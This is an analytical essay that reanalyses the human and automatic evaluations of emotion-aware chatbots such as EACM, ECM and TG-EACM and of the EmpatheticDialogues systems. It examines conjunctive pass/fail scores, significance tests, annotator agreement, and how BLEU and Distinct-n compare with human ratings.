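Wei and colleagues sampled 200 posts and collected one reply to each from four systems. Three graduate students from outside text processing labelled each reply 0 or 1 for meaning and 0 or 1 for emotion, and the third student settled any conflict. The quality of a reply is then:

Q = S_emotion ∧ S_semantics

This is the conjunctive score, with ∧ meaning "and".

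The first baseline was plain Seq2seq, which ignores emotion. ECM and Seq2seq-emb (the same design as Emb in the ECM study) both need an emotion category. Wei and colleagues used a classifier to predict the post's emotion, then gave both systems the emotion most common in replies to such posts in the data. The classifier's mistakes therefore affect both systems' results, and a better way of choosing the category might have improved them.

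It isn't clear how emotional the 200 posts were. The researchers had an ordinary test set and also built a set of 1,000 conversations chosen for their emotion, but they write only that the posts came from "the test set". This matters because a reply can hardly clash with a post that has no emotion.

| System | Meaning passes | Emotion passes | Both pass | Only emotion passes | Only meaning passes | Neither passes |
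|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq | 39.0% | 81.5% | 36.0% | 45.5% | 3.0% | 15.5% |
| Seq2seq-emb | 28.0% | 79.5% | 25.0% | 54.5% | 3.0% | 17.5% |
| ECM | 35.5% | 87.0% | 31.0% | 56.0% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| EACM | 41.5% | 88.5% | 39.0% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 9.0% |

The last four columns cover every possible outcome and add up to 100%. Every figure is a multiple of 0.5%, as expected if each of the 200 replies has one final pair of labels. For example, EACM's 39.0% is 78 replies.

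Wei and colleagues emphasise that EACM's joint rate is 25.81% higher than ECM's. This is a relative increase, from 31.0% to 39.0%. But ECM came third, and EACM's relative increase over the runner-up, Seq2seq, is only 8.3%.

*Target Guided Emotion Aware Chat Machine* repeats the human scores of these four systems and adds those of TG-EACM. The repeated scores are a little puzzling because the older systems' Distinct-n values changed between the two papers. If the researchers had retrained the systems or generated new replies, the old human scores would be for different replies. The annotators may also have judged TG-EACM separately from the other systems, perhaps more than a year later.

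### The average and the joint rate disagree about ECM

If the two pass rates are simply averaged, ECM beats Seq2seq:

- ECM: (0.355 + 0.870) ÷ 2 = 0.6125
- Seq2seq: (0.390 + 0.815) ÷ 2 = 0.6025

The joint rate reverses the order, with 0.310 for ECM and 0.360 for Seq2seq. EACM is first and Seq2seq-emb last by either method.

The reversal happens because the average gives half a point to a reply that passes one test. ECM has 121 such replies and Seq2seq has 97, which more than makes up for ECM's ten fewer good ones. If a half-right reply is worth w times as much as a good one, the two systems tie when:

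0.360 + 0.485w = 0.310 + 0.605w

This gives w = 0.42. Averaging sets w at 0.5, just above the tie, and the conjunctive rule sets it at 0.

The four-cell figures strengthen the case for ranking the models by replies that pass both tests. ECM passed the emotion test 11 more times than Seq2seq, but it passed 10 fewer times among replies that made sense (62 against 72) and 21 more times among replies that didn't (112 against 91). So ECM's whole advantage on emotion comes from replies that were irrelevant or hard to understand. Wei and colleagues note that their method for choosing ECM's emotion category tended to pick "other", meaning no particular emotion. A reply with no particular emotion is unlikely to seem emotionally out of place, which could explain why so many of ECM's irrelevant replies passed the emotion test.

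The result also looks very different from the ECM study's, where ECM's joint rate was three times Seq2seq's. Annotators in that study judged emotion consistency. When annotators instead judged whether the emotion suited the post, ECM's advantage disappeared. The change of question may not be the only reason, because the studies differ in other ways, such as the automatic choice of category.

### How much the emotion test changes

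Replies that passed on meaning were usually more likely to pass on emotion as well.

| System | Emotion pass rate when meaning passes | Emotion pass rate when meaning fails | Joint rate | Joint rate if the tests were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq | 92.3% | 74.6% | 36.0% | 31.8% |
| Seq2seq-emb | 89.3% | 75.7% | 25.0% | 22.3% |
| ECM | 87.3% | 86.8% | 31.0% | 30.9% |
| EACM | 94.0% | 84.6% | 39.0% | 36.7% |

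Across all four systems, replies passed on emotion 91% of the time when they passed on meaning and 80% of the time when they failed on meaning. ECM was the exception, with almost no relationship between the two. A positive relationship makes sense because a reply that addresses a sad post will often pick up its mood, though here too the annotators may just have been generous to replies they liked.

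Because of this relationship and the lenient emotion test, requiring replies to pass both tests changes the results very little. Between 80% and 91% of each system's replies pass on emotion. The joint rate can fall below the meaning score only through replies that make sense but have the wrong emotion, and each system had between 5 and 9 of those in the 2019 results. The joint rate is never more than 4.5 percentage points below the meaning score, and the four systems rank in the same order with or without the emotion test.

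Wei and colleagues credit EACM with reducing the share of replies that have the right meaning but the wrong emotion. Seq2seq produced 6 such replies, ECM produced 9 and EACM produced 5. One fewer than Seq2seq, or four fewer than ECM, is very weak evidence that a system has learned how emotions interact in conversation.

The same kind of rule mattered much more in the ECM study, where a harder emotion test left ECM's joint rate 24.2 points below its rate of top marks for Content. Combining two tests adds information only if a reasonable number of replies fail each one. Here, nearly all the differences in the joint rate come from whether replies made sense.

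### Seventy-eight good replies against seventy-two

EACM wrote 78 good replies and Seq2seq wrote 72, a difference of 3 percentage points. Treating the replies as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −6.5 to +12.5 points for this difference. Both systems answered the same posts, so a paired comparison can be more precise.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard choice for such paired results. The test uses only the posts where exactly one system wrote a good reply. If the systems are equally good, each is equally likely to have written that reply. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

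EACM's lead of six could come from many different splits:

| Only EACM's reply is good | Only Seq2seq's reply is good | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 33 | 27 | about 0.5 |

EACM's lead of 78 good replies to 72 is significant only if Seq2seq never wrote a good reply where EACM wrote a bad one. Wei and colleagues initialised EACM from a trained Seq2seq model, so the two probably succeeded on many of the same posts, but it would be surprising if EACM succeeded on all 72 posts where Seq2seq did.

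The exact test is strict. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, call exact methods overly conservative and recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction. With that version, the 7–1 split gives p = 0.04, but the 8–2 split is still not significant, at 0.07. EACM's advantage over Seq2seq would therefore remain significant with one post in Seq2seq's favour instead of none.

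Wei and colleagues state that EACM's improvements over the baselines are significant on all metrics, but they don't name a test. *Target Guided Emotion Aware Chat Machine* gives p-values but doesn't name the test either. Neither paper includes the labels of individual replies, so readers can't count the posts on which two systems differed. They can still calculate the smallest p-value consistent with each lead by assuming that every difference favoured EACM.

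| EACM's lead out of 200 replies (smallest possible exact p) | Meaning | Emotion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over Seq2seq | 5 (0.06) | 14 (below 0.001) | 6 (0.03) |
| Over ECM | 12 (below 0.001) | 3 (0.25) | 16 (below 0.001) |
| Over Seq2seq-emb | 27 (below 0.001) | 18 (below 0.001) | 28 (below 0.001) |

The lead of three over ECM on emotion can't be significant under the exact test, the mid-p version or the usual large-sample version, however the results were distributed across the posts. The statement about all metrics is therefore wrong if it refers to the final labels and a paired test. A test that treated the three students' judgements as separate data might give smaller p-values, but judgements of the same reply aren't independent.

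Some of EACM's other leads are much more certain. Its joint lead over Seq2seq-emb, 78 posts to 50, would be significant (p ≈ 0.02) even if the two systems had never both succeeded on the same post. Its joint lead over ECM is less certain. It is significant if the two systems differed on fewer than about 60 posts, which is plausible for related models, but the published figures don't show how many posts they differed on.

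Making nine comparisons also raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring smaller p-values for most of them. Since two of the nine must have p-values above 0.05 in the exact test, the joint lead over Seq2seq would need a p-value below about 0.017. Its lowest possible p-value is 0.03, so it fails whatever the individual labels were. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents software for this kind of analysis, including McNemar's test and Holm's correction. In a demonstration on nine language models tested on 14,042 exam questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction. Those gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points. A gap of 3 points on only 200 replies is a far weaker basis for a ranking.

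The EACM study was not unusually small. The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) found that the median human evaluation used 100 generated texts. Card and colleagues reviewed papers from one 2019 conference and found that only 18% of experiments with rating scales used more than 200 items. They calculate that the most common design, 100 items with three raters, will often miss differences smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

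A similar calculation works for pass/fail labels. Suppose that EACM really is 3 points better than Seq2seq and that the two differ on 30% of posts. An experiment with 200 posts would then have only about a 12% chance of finding a significant difference, and raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 2,600 posts. When a small study does find a significant difference, it also tends to overestimate its size. With 200 posts, the measured difference would have to be at least about 7.6 points to be significant, which is two and a half times the true difference.

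### When both labels have to be right

Apart from sampling error, the labels themselves may be wrong. *Target Guided Emotion Aware Chat Machine* reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.492 for meaning and 0.823 for emotion. If the students' pass rates were close to those in the final 2019 labels, two students agreed about 77% of the time on meaning and 95% on emotion. The kappa for emotion is high despite the prevalence problem, so the students evidently agreed about the failures too, as one might expect when only obvious clashes count as failures.

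The 77% agreement on meaning implies that the three students split two to one on about 35% of replies, or 70 out of 200. One student changing their mind could have reversed any of those labels, and EACM had only six more replies than Seq2seq that passed both tests.

Requiring a reply to pass both tests compounds such errors, because a good reply scores 1 only if both its labels are correct. If errors on meaning and emotion are unrelated, the probability of this is the product of the two labelling accuracies. With 90% accuracy on each, it is 81%. A third criterion with the same accuracy would lower it to 73%.

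The kappas give a rough estimate of the students' accuracy in this study. If their errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, the agreement rates imply that a single student was right about 86% of the time on meaning and 98% on emotion. A majority of three would be right about 95% of the time on meaning and 99.8% on emotion.

| What the reply deserves | Chance of scoring 1 with one annotator | Chance of scoring 1 with a majority of three |
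|---|---|---|
| Pass on both | 84% | 95% |
| Pass on emotion only | 13% | 5% |
| Pass on meaning only | 2% | 0.2% |
| Fail on both | 0.3% | below 0.1% |

Taking a majority vote removes most of the labelling errors, and nearly all that remain come from the meaning label. If EACM's published counts were correct, a new panel would wrongly reject about four of its 78 good replies and wrongly accept about five of the 99 that passed only on emotion. The total would hardly change, but about nine replies would have the wrong score. The errors would also narrow the gaps between systems, because a system with fewer good replies often has more replies that failed only one test and could be wrongly accepted. Seq2seq's lead of 10 over ECM would shrink to about 8.

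This estimate is probably optimistic because it leaves out mistakes that the students shared. Errors in the two labels may also be related. Someone who misreads a post could get both labels wrong, which would make multiplying a and b inaccurate.

### Is a half-right reply worth anything?

The case for requiring a reply to pass both tests is that one bad fault can spoil the whole reply. A relevant answer is still bad if it laughs at somebody's grief. Wei and colleagues argue that emotional conflicts can reduce a user's satisfaction, though they did not measure satisfaction in this experiment.

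In the four-cell table, replies that passed only on emotion outnumber those that passed only on meaning by at least twelve to one for every system. Averaging the two scores would therefore give half credit mostly to replies that were inoffensive but irrelevant or hard to understand. Such replies account for 0.28 of ECM's average score of 0.6125, or nearly half. Since a reply can easily avoid an evident clash by saying nothing emotional, averaging could encourage developers to build bland chatbots that don't answer the post.

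A zero doesn't show whether a reply failed on meaning, emotion or both, so developers can't use the joint rate alone to decide what to fix first. The four-cell table separates these failures. Of EACM's 122 failed replies, 99 failed only on meaning, 5 only on emotion and 18 on both, so relevance and clarity need the most work. The table needs no extra annotation once both criteria have been labelled, and readers who dislike the conjunctive rule can use it to calculate an average or apply their own weights.

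The table can't show differences of degree because the students never recorded any. In one post, a user complains angrily that somebody is still at large and nobody is doing anything about it. Seq2seq replies "What is happening?!?" and EACM replies "Holy crap, what's going on there?" Wei and colleagues praise the second reply for its emotional wording. But neither reply clashes with the post, so both would presumably pass the emotion test and receive the same label.

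*Emotional Conversation Generation with Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network* (2020) instead rates content and emotion on separate scales from 0 to 2. For emotion, 2 means accurate and appropriate, 1 means inaccurate but appropriate, and 0 means neither. This separates an acceptable emotion from the best one, and researchers can convert the scores to pass/fail by choosing a threshold. A threshold of 1 would be close to Wei and colleagues' lenient test, while a threshold of 2 would make the rule that a reply must pass both tests much stricter. The content scale is less well designed. It gives 2 to a grammatical and relevant reply, 1 to a grammatical but irrelevant one, and 0 to one that is neither, so a relevant reply with bad grammar has no score.

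*Socio-Emotional Response Generation* (2024) uses a more recent protocol that limits the detailed questions to the best replies. Two experts each choose the three best replies to a conversation, without knowing which system wrote each reply or which one is the human reference. They then label the logical, emotional and social consistency of every reply that either of them chose, including whether its emotional tone is adequate. This avoids spending time judging the emotion of incoherent replies and gives more detail than two binary labels. But the experts don't label the weaker replies, so the labels can't be used to calculate the joint rate for everything a system writes.

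## The same five systems ranked by people, BLEU and Distinct-n

*Target Guided Emotion Aware Chat Machine* reports BLEU, Distinct-n and human scores for EACM, its successor TG-EACM and the three older systems. The joint rate in the last column is the share of 200 replies that passed for both meaning and emotion.

| System | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
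| TG-EACM | 0.0839 | 0.4070 | 0.2708 | 0.1832 | 0.390 |
| EACM | 0.0819 | 0.2840 | 0.2305 | 0.1518 | 0.390 |
| Seq2seq | 0.0666 | 0.2147 | 0.2429 | 0.1589 | 0.360 |
| ECM | 0.0603 | 0.2070 | 0.2316 | 0.1525 | 0.310 |
| Seq2seq-emb | 0.0691 | 0.2426 | 0.2229 | 0.1470 | 0.250 |

Distinct-1 and Distinct-2 put the systems in the same order, and so do BLEU-1 and BLEU-2. That leaves three rankings to compare:

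| Place | People | Distinct-n | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TG-EACM and EACM (tied) | TG-EACM | TG-EACM |
| 2 | – | EACM | Seq2seq |
| 3 | Seq2seq | Seq2seq-emb | ECM |
| 4 | ECM | Seq2seq | EACM |
| 5 | Seq2seq-emb | ECM | Seq2seq-emb |

### Where the rankings disagree

Because of the tie, the human scores rank only nine of the ten pairs of systems. Distinct-n and BLEU each match the human order on seven of those nine. Both of Distinct-n's mismatches involve Seq2seq-emb, and both of BLEU's involve EACM.

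Seq2seq-emb comes third on Distinct-n, although only 28% of its replies passed the human evaluation of meaning. Wei and colleagues think inserting an emotion category interrupts the writing process and makes the sentences hard to understand. Those sentences may also explain the high Distinct-n, since garbled text contains word pairs that no fluent reply would. Seq2seq-emb's Distinct-1 is 4% above Seq2seq's, but its Distinct-2 is 13% above, which is consistent with the system putting familiar words in strange orders.

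EACM produced 78 good replies and ECM produced 62, yet ECM scored slightly higher on BLEU. Their BLEU-1 gap of 0.0011 is too small to mean much, but Seq2seq's lead over EACM is larger, at 0.0124. EACM's more varied wording may have reduced its matches with the reference replies, as probably happened with the human replies in the study by Gupta and colleagues. Ranking Seq2seq above EACM may also not be a mistake, since the annotators rated only six more of EACM's replies as good.

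The oddest result is that TG-EACM scored 43% higher than EACM on Distinct-2, 21% higher on BLEU-2 and 17% higher on BLEU-1, yet both systems had 78 good replies. TG-EACM had five more replies that passed on emotion and one fewer that passed on meaning.

A tie in a sample of this size doesn't show that the two systems are equally good. If the replies are independent, the 95% interval around the observed difference of zero is about ±9.6 percentage points. That interval includes a 17% improvement in the joint rate, from 39.0% to 45.8%, but not a 43% improvement, so the joint rate almost certainly didn't rise as steeply as Distinct-2.

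TG-EACM's jump in Distinct-2 is strange because its Distinct-1 rose by only 2%. Its Distinct-2 is 4.9 times its Distinct-1, compared with 3.2 to 3.5 times for the other four systems. Either TG-EACM combined a similar range of words in many more ways, or somebody calculated its score differently. Garbled sentences are a less convincing explanation here than for Seq2seq-emb, since TG-EACM's meaning score hardly changed.

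With the standard formula, dividing BLEU-2 by BLEU-1 cancels the brevity penalty and leaves √(p₂/p₁). This ratio rose only from 0.659 to 0.677, so most of the BLEU gain came from something that raised both scores together. TG-EACM's replies may have shared more single words with the references, or they may have been longer and received a smaller brevity penalty. The published tables don't include reply lengths, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

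TG-EACM's replies may also have improved in ways that pass/fail labels can't record. For example, an annotator could reasonably pass both systems' replies to a post expressing amazement at an effect of coffee. EACM replies "What on earth is this thing?", while TG-EACM says it has the same feeling when drinking it and that it's really great.

### What five systems can show

TG-EACM and EACM share the top two places, so each gets rank 1.5 in the Spearman calculation. The correlation with the human scores is 0.67 for Distinct-n and 0.56 for BLEU. The two metrics have a correlation of only 0.2 with each other.

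Chance could easily produce these moderately encouraging correlations. If the five systems were ranked at random, with all 120 possible orders equally likely, the correlation would be at least as far from zero as the one for Distinct-n in 27% of cases, and as the one for BLEU in 40%. Only an order with no mismatches would have been significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.03), and the next best possible result has a p-value of 0.10.

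Rough 95% intervals run from −0.5 to 0.98 for Distinct-n and from −0.6 to 0.97 for BLEU, so either metric could be excellent at ranking systems of this kind or worse than guessing. The lack of significance therefore doesn't show that the metrics are useless.

Small changes to the data show how little the correlations can bear:

| Change | Distinct-n | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (scores as published) | 0.67 | 0.56 |
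| TG-EACM has one more good reply | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| EACM has one more good reply | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| EACM's BLEU scores are 0.002 higher | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Seq2seq-emb is left out | 0.95 | 0.11 |

One reply out of 200 can move BLEU's correlation from 0.56 to 0.70 or 0.40. Excluding Seq2seq-emb makes Distinct-n look nearly perfect and BLEU look worthless.

*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) explains that noise in human labels keeps even a perfect metric from reaching a correlation of 1, and that a high correlation can be a coincidence that wouldn't recur if the experiment were repeated.

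Scoring individual replies gives far more data than comparing whole systems. In *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), most system-level correlations between metrics and human judgements were not significant, while all the sentence-level ones were, although agreement at that level was fairly low. The annotators here labelled 200 replies from each of five systems, so a similar analysis could compare BLEU with human labels on 1,000 replies, but it would need the individual labels, which neither paper includes. Distinct-n describes a set of replies, so testing it properly would take more systems, about ten for a correlation of 0.67 to be significant.

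### Why BLEU came back

In 2019, Wei and colleagues decided against BLEU because Liu and colleagues had found that it correlates weakly with human judgement. *Target Guided Emotion Aware Chat Machine* cites the same study as evidence that automatic evaluation is difficult, but still reports BLEU.

It gives two reasons. The first is precedent for using Distinct-n and BLEU, for which it cites the ECM study. But that study rejected BLEU and used neither metric, so the citation doesn't support the choice.

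The second reason, that BLEU reflects how well a model can learn to respond from the training set, is easier to defend. The references are replies that people wrote on Weibo, so a higher BLEU suggests that a model has learned more of how people write there. But it is much weaker evidence of the "high-quality responses" that the researchers infer from their automatic scores.

The change of metric also favored the new system, TG-EACM, which comes first on BLEU. Judging by the later scores, EACM would have come third out of four on BLEU in the 2019 paper, behind plain Seq2seq. There is no evidence that this influenced the choice of metric, but the comparison would be more convincing if the group had reported the same metrics both times.

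### Varied words and varied emotions

Both papers argue that Distinct-n can indirectly reflect emotional diversity, because sentences with diverse emotions are likely to contain a greater variety of words.

Neither study measured emotional diversity, the number of different emotions a system's replies express. The closest available measure is the emotion pass rate, the share of replies whose emotion doesn't clash with the post. ECM has the third-highest pass rate (87.0%) but the lowest Distinct-n, while Seq2seq-emb has the lowest pass rate (79.5%) but the third-highest Distinct-n. Across the five systems, Distinct-n has a correlation of 0.6 with both the emotion scores and the meaning scores, so these results don't suggest that it is more closely related to emotion than to meaning.

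ECM's sample replies show how a system can be both emotional and repetitive. When the required emotion is sadness, it answers a post about pitiable children with "Poor children, poor children." It gives the same answer to a post that calls a woman blessed to have her friends.

This evidence counts against using Distinct-n as a proxy for emotional appropriateness, but it doesn't refute the claim about diversity. The category chosen for ECM tended to be "other", so its replies may have been emotionally uniform. If they were, we would expect a low Distinct-n under that claim.

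A made-up example tests the reasoning better. The replies "i am sad", "i am angry", "i am happy" and "i am scared" express four emotions but use only six different words out of 12, so their Distinct-1 is 0.50. The replies "what awful news", "that sounds painful", "so very sorry" and "poor old you" express only sympathy, but their 12 words are all different, so their Distinct-1 is 1.00, twice as high.

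Real replies might still follow the pattern that Wei and colleagues expect. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* suggests testing this in future work by having people write sets of texts with a specified number of different sentiments, then checking whether a metric rises with that number. The paper's existing results for diversity of content are not promising. For crowdworkers' replies to Reddit comments, Distinct-n had a correlation of 0.34 with whether the content of a set was similar or different, compared with 0.63 for human ratings of diversity. Distinct-n correlated much more strongly, at 0.89, with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words.

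As a simpler check, Wei and colleagues could have used the emotion classifier they already had to count how often each system's replies fell into each category. The classifier's mistakes would have added noise, but the counts would at least have measured emotion.

### New scores beside old labels

The Distinct-n values of the four older systems changed between the two papers:

| System | Distinct-1, 2019 → 2020 | Rise | Distinct-2, 2019 → 2020 | Rise |
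|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq | 0.0608 → 0.0666 | 9.5% | 0.2104 → 0.2147 | 2.0% |
| Seq2seq-emb | 0.0628 → 0.0691 | 10.0% | 0.2370 → 0.2426 | 2.4% |
| ECM | 0.0551 → 0.0603 | 9.4% | 0.2022 → 0.2070 | 2.4% |
| EACM | 0.0745 → 0.0819 | 9.9% | 0.2749 → 0.2840 | 3.3% |

The human results for these systems stayed exactly the same, including all 16 percentages in the breakdown of passes and failures. The group must have reused the old labels, because the students often disagreed about meaning and a fresh round of labelling would almost certainly have changed some of the percentages.

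The table suggests that the old labels still apply to the same replies. Each score rose by nearly the same proportion for every system, whereas retraining four systems would probably have changed their scores by different amounts, perhaps in different directions. Counting words differently could cause such a uniform rise, and so could scoring fewer replies, since Distinct-n falls as the amount of text grows. Both papers also describe greedy search, in which a model always picks the most likely next word, so an unchanged model would give the same reply to the same post.

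The tie between EACM and TG-EACM is more doubtful. If annotators judged TG-EACM's replies in a later session, they may have been slightly stricter or more lenient than before, and different ratings on a few replies would break the tie. Mixing some of the old replies into the new batch would have revealed such a change in strictness.

### Four changes to one reply

Rankings of whole systems mix many kinds of success and failure, so it is easier to see what affects each score by changing a single reply in one way at a time. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) designed 34 kinds of change, each aimed at a particular quality such as fluency or relevance, and asked people how much each change would alter their scores. For several of the changes, the effect on the 25 metrics they tested didn't match the effect on people's scores.

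The driving-test post can serve as a small example. The reference reply is "i am so sorry to hear that", and the system's original reply is identical. For Distinct-1, suppose the reply is one of 100, each seven words long, and the whole set contains 140 different words. Suppose also that the other 99 replies contain all the everyday words used below. The pass/fail labels are those an annotator would probably give under Wei and colleagues' rules.

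| Reply | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | Distinct-1 of the set | Meaning | Emotion | Conjunctive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "i am so sorry to hear that" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.200 | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| Paraphrase: "oh no that must be really disappointing" | 0.14 | 0 | 0.201 | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| Emotional clash: "i am so happy to hear that" | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.200 | Pass | Fail | 0 |
| Irrelevant but unusual: "purple walruses seldom negotiate with elderly astronomers" | 0 | 0 | 0.209 | Fail | Pass | 0 |
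| Stock answer: "i do not know much about that" | 0.29 | 0 | 0.200 | Fail | Pass | 0 |

The paraphrase is as kind as the original, but its BLEU-1 is half that of the stock answer, which shares "i" and "that" with the reference. The conjunctive score stays at 1, and Distinct-1 barely changes because "disappointing" is the only new word in the set.

The emotional clash keeps most of its BLEU score. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, found the same in an experiment on translation metrics. They changed one word in each of 100 restaurant reviews, either reversing the sentiment or preserving it. The average scores for the two kinds of change differed by at most 3 points out of 100 on all three metrics. Replacing "best" with "worst" in a sentence about pizza gave a BLEU of 0.73, while replacing "crusted" with "layer" gave 0.76. That gap probably has nothing to do with sentiment,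 because "best" is in the middle of the sentence and belongs to more four-word sequences than "crusted", the second-to-last word.

BERTScore gave the same two pizza sentences 0.86 and 0.90, because opposites tend to have similar embeddings. These sentences were near-copies of the reference, which chatbot replies rarely are. A chatbot reply that clashes with the reference is more likely to get a low BLEU score, but so is a suitable reply.

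The sentence about walruses gets the highest Distinct-1 in the table because it adds six new words to the set. Its BLEU score is correctly 0, but the paraphrase also gets a BLEU-2 of 0. Relevant and irrelevant replies often get similar BLEU scores in real data too. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* tested how well BLEU separates relevant replies from random ones. With a single reference, BLEU-1 was right 61% of the time, BLEU-2 58%, and BLEU-4 51%, which is barely better than guessing.

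The conjunctive score is 0 for the cheerful reply, the reply about walruses and the stock answer, although a user would probably find the cheerful reply much worse than the stock answer. Even the separate labels don't distinguish the reply about walruses from the stock answer.

Of the three measures, only Distinct-n is sure to detect a system that repeats one stock answer across the whole set. If all 100 posts contained bad news and the system answered each with "i am so sorry to hear that", the joint rate could be 100%, while Distinct-1 would fall from 0.20 to 0.01.

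## EmpatheticDialogues: separate ratings for empathy, relevance and fluency

The main alternative to a conjunctive score is to rate each quality on its own scale and keep the ratings separate. For empathetic chatbots, researchers usually use the version from *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018), which also introduced the dataset that most later researchers in this area use.

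### Conversations about a feeling

EmpatheticDialogues contains 24,850 short conversations written by 810 crowdworkers. One worker, the speaker, picked one of 32 emotions, such as "proud" or "lonely", and described a situation in which they had felt that way. The speaker then talked about it with a second worker, the listener, who saw neither the emotion word nor the description. In one conversation, the speaker has been hearing strange noises around the house at night, and the listener replies, "oh no! That's scary!" Chatbots tested on the dataset take the listener's part and don't see the emotion word or the description either.

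For the human evaluation, 221 crowdworkers rated replies in sets of ten, each from a different system. They answered three questions on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much):

- Empathy: does the reply show understanding of the speaker's feelings?
- Relevance: is it appropriate to the conversation and on topic?
- Fluency: is it understandable, and does the language seem accurate?

Every system received at least 100 ratings on each scale.

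### Human scores beside BLEU

Rashkin and colleagues tested retrieval systems and generators, which write their own replies. They first trained all of the systems on Reddit conversations, then trained some further on EmpatheticDialogues. Some also received a classifier's guess at the topic or emotion of the conversation, in the form of a label. The stronger retrieval systems were built on BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on books and Wikipedia. The BLEU column shows the average of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 on a scale of 0 to 100.

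| System | BLEU | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, Reddit only | 5.01 | 2.31 | 2.21 | 3.89 |
| Generator, further training | 6.27 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 4.30 |
| Generator, further training and topic label | 4.17 | 3.09 | 3.12 | 4.41 |
| Retrieval, Reddit only | 4.10 | 2.82 | 3.03 | 4.14 |
| Retrieval, further training | 5.88 | 3.76 | 3.76 | 4.37 |
| BERT retrieval, further training and topic label | 6.18 | 4.03 | 3.98 | 4.65 |
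| Human replies | – | 4.19 | 4.55 | 4.68 |

Across all 16 systems in the main comparison, BLEU scores and empathy ratings have a Spearman correlation of about 0.73, but much of this comes from systems that took their replies from Reddit and scored low on both. Among the ten systems with a BLEU above 5.5, the correlation is only 0.07.

The generator with further training has the highest BLEU of the 16 systems, but its empathy score is 0.78 below that of the best BERT system, a gap of about five standard errors. Adding the topic label cut the generator's BLEU by a third, to below that of the Reddit-only generator. Its empathy score fell by only 0.16, which could be due to chance, and people still rated it far more empathetic than the Reddit-only generator.

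The same generator shows why separate scales are useful. When a speaker mentions that someone came to their door with a gun, it replies "I'm glad to hear that." The English is correct, and the system has the highest fluency score of the four generators. Its empathy score is more than a point lower, so a developer can see that the problem is empathy rather than fluency.

### The same scales with different raters

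Three later studies adopted these scales. In *MoEL*, Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019) built a chatbot that has a separate component for each of the 32 emotions and blends their outputs according to the emotion it detects. In *EmpDG*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) added information about individual emotional words and trained their system using the user's next message. In *EmpHi*, Chen, Li and Yang (2022) noticed that existing systems expressed sympathy too often, while people also ask questions, agree or acknowledge what happened. Their system selects one of these intentions before it replies.

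Each study sampled 100 dialogues. Because all three rated MoEL, and three of the four studies rated human replies from the dataset, their scores can be compared:

| Study | Raters | MoEL (empathy / relevance / fluency) | Human replies (empathy / relevance / fluency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | 221 crowdworkers in total | – | 4.19 / 4.55 / 4.68 |
| Lin and colleagues | 3 crowdworkers per reply | 3.44 / 3.70 / 3.47 | 3.93 / 3.93 / 3.35 |
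| Li, Chen and colleagues | 3 professional annotators | 3.47 / 3.88 / 3.68 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 volunteers with master's degrees | 3.18 / 3.18 / 3.95 | 4.04 / 4.40 / 4.56 |

Human replies scored 4.68 for fluency in one study and 3.35 in another, where they scored lower than MoEL's replies. The studies drew different samples, and Chen and colleagues retrained MoEL themselves, but the replies are unlikely to have differed this much. The raters probably understood the scale differently. Researchers therefore can't compare a chatbot's score of 3.5 in one paper with a 3.3 in another, and have to get the older systems rated again alongside their own, as these studies did.

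Lin and colleagues reported BLEU only for reference. BLEU ranked their three systems in the opposite order to the empathy and relevance ratings, although the BLEU scores were very close (2.90 to 3.02). Li, Chen and colleagues replaced BLEU with perplexity and Distinct-n. Chen and colleagues kept BLEU and described the automatic results as consistent with the human ones. Their system ranked first on both, but a multitask Transformer ranked second on BLEU and last on all three human scales.

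BLEU and measures of empathy diverge further for large language models. In *Towards a Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Empathetic Conversational Systems*, Raamkumar and Loh (2024) measured a BLEU of 0.009 for GPT-3.5 on this dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.024 to 0.027 for four specialised empathetic chatbots. But GPT-3.5 scored higher than all four on an automatic measure of whether a reply shows understanding of the person's situation. A model that was not trained on the crowdworkers' short replies is unlikely to phrase things as they did.

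### Equal averages, different replies

Suppose two chatbots answer the same four posts, and a reply passes a criterion if it scores at least 4.

| | System A (empathy, relevance) | System B (empathy, relevance) |
|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 5, 5 | 5, 1 |
| Post 2 | 5, 5 | 5, 1 |
| Post 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Post 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Average | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Joint rate | 50% | 0% |

Suppose System A gives two replies that are both empathetic and relevant, and two that are neither. System B responds to a user who failed a driving test either with sympathy about a cat or with the test centre's opening hours, so its replies are empathetic or relevant but never both. The two systems would tie in a paper that reports only average ratings.

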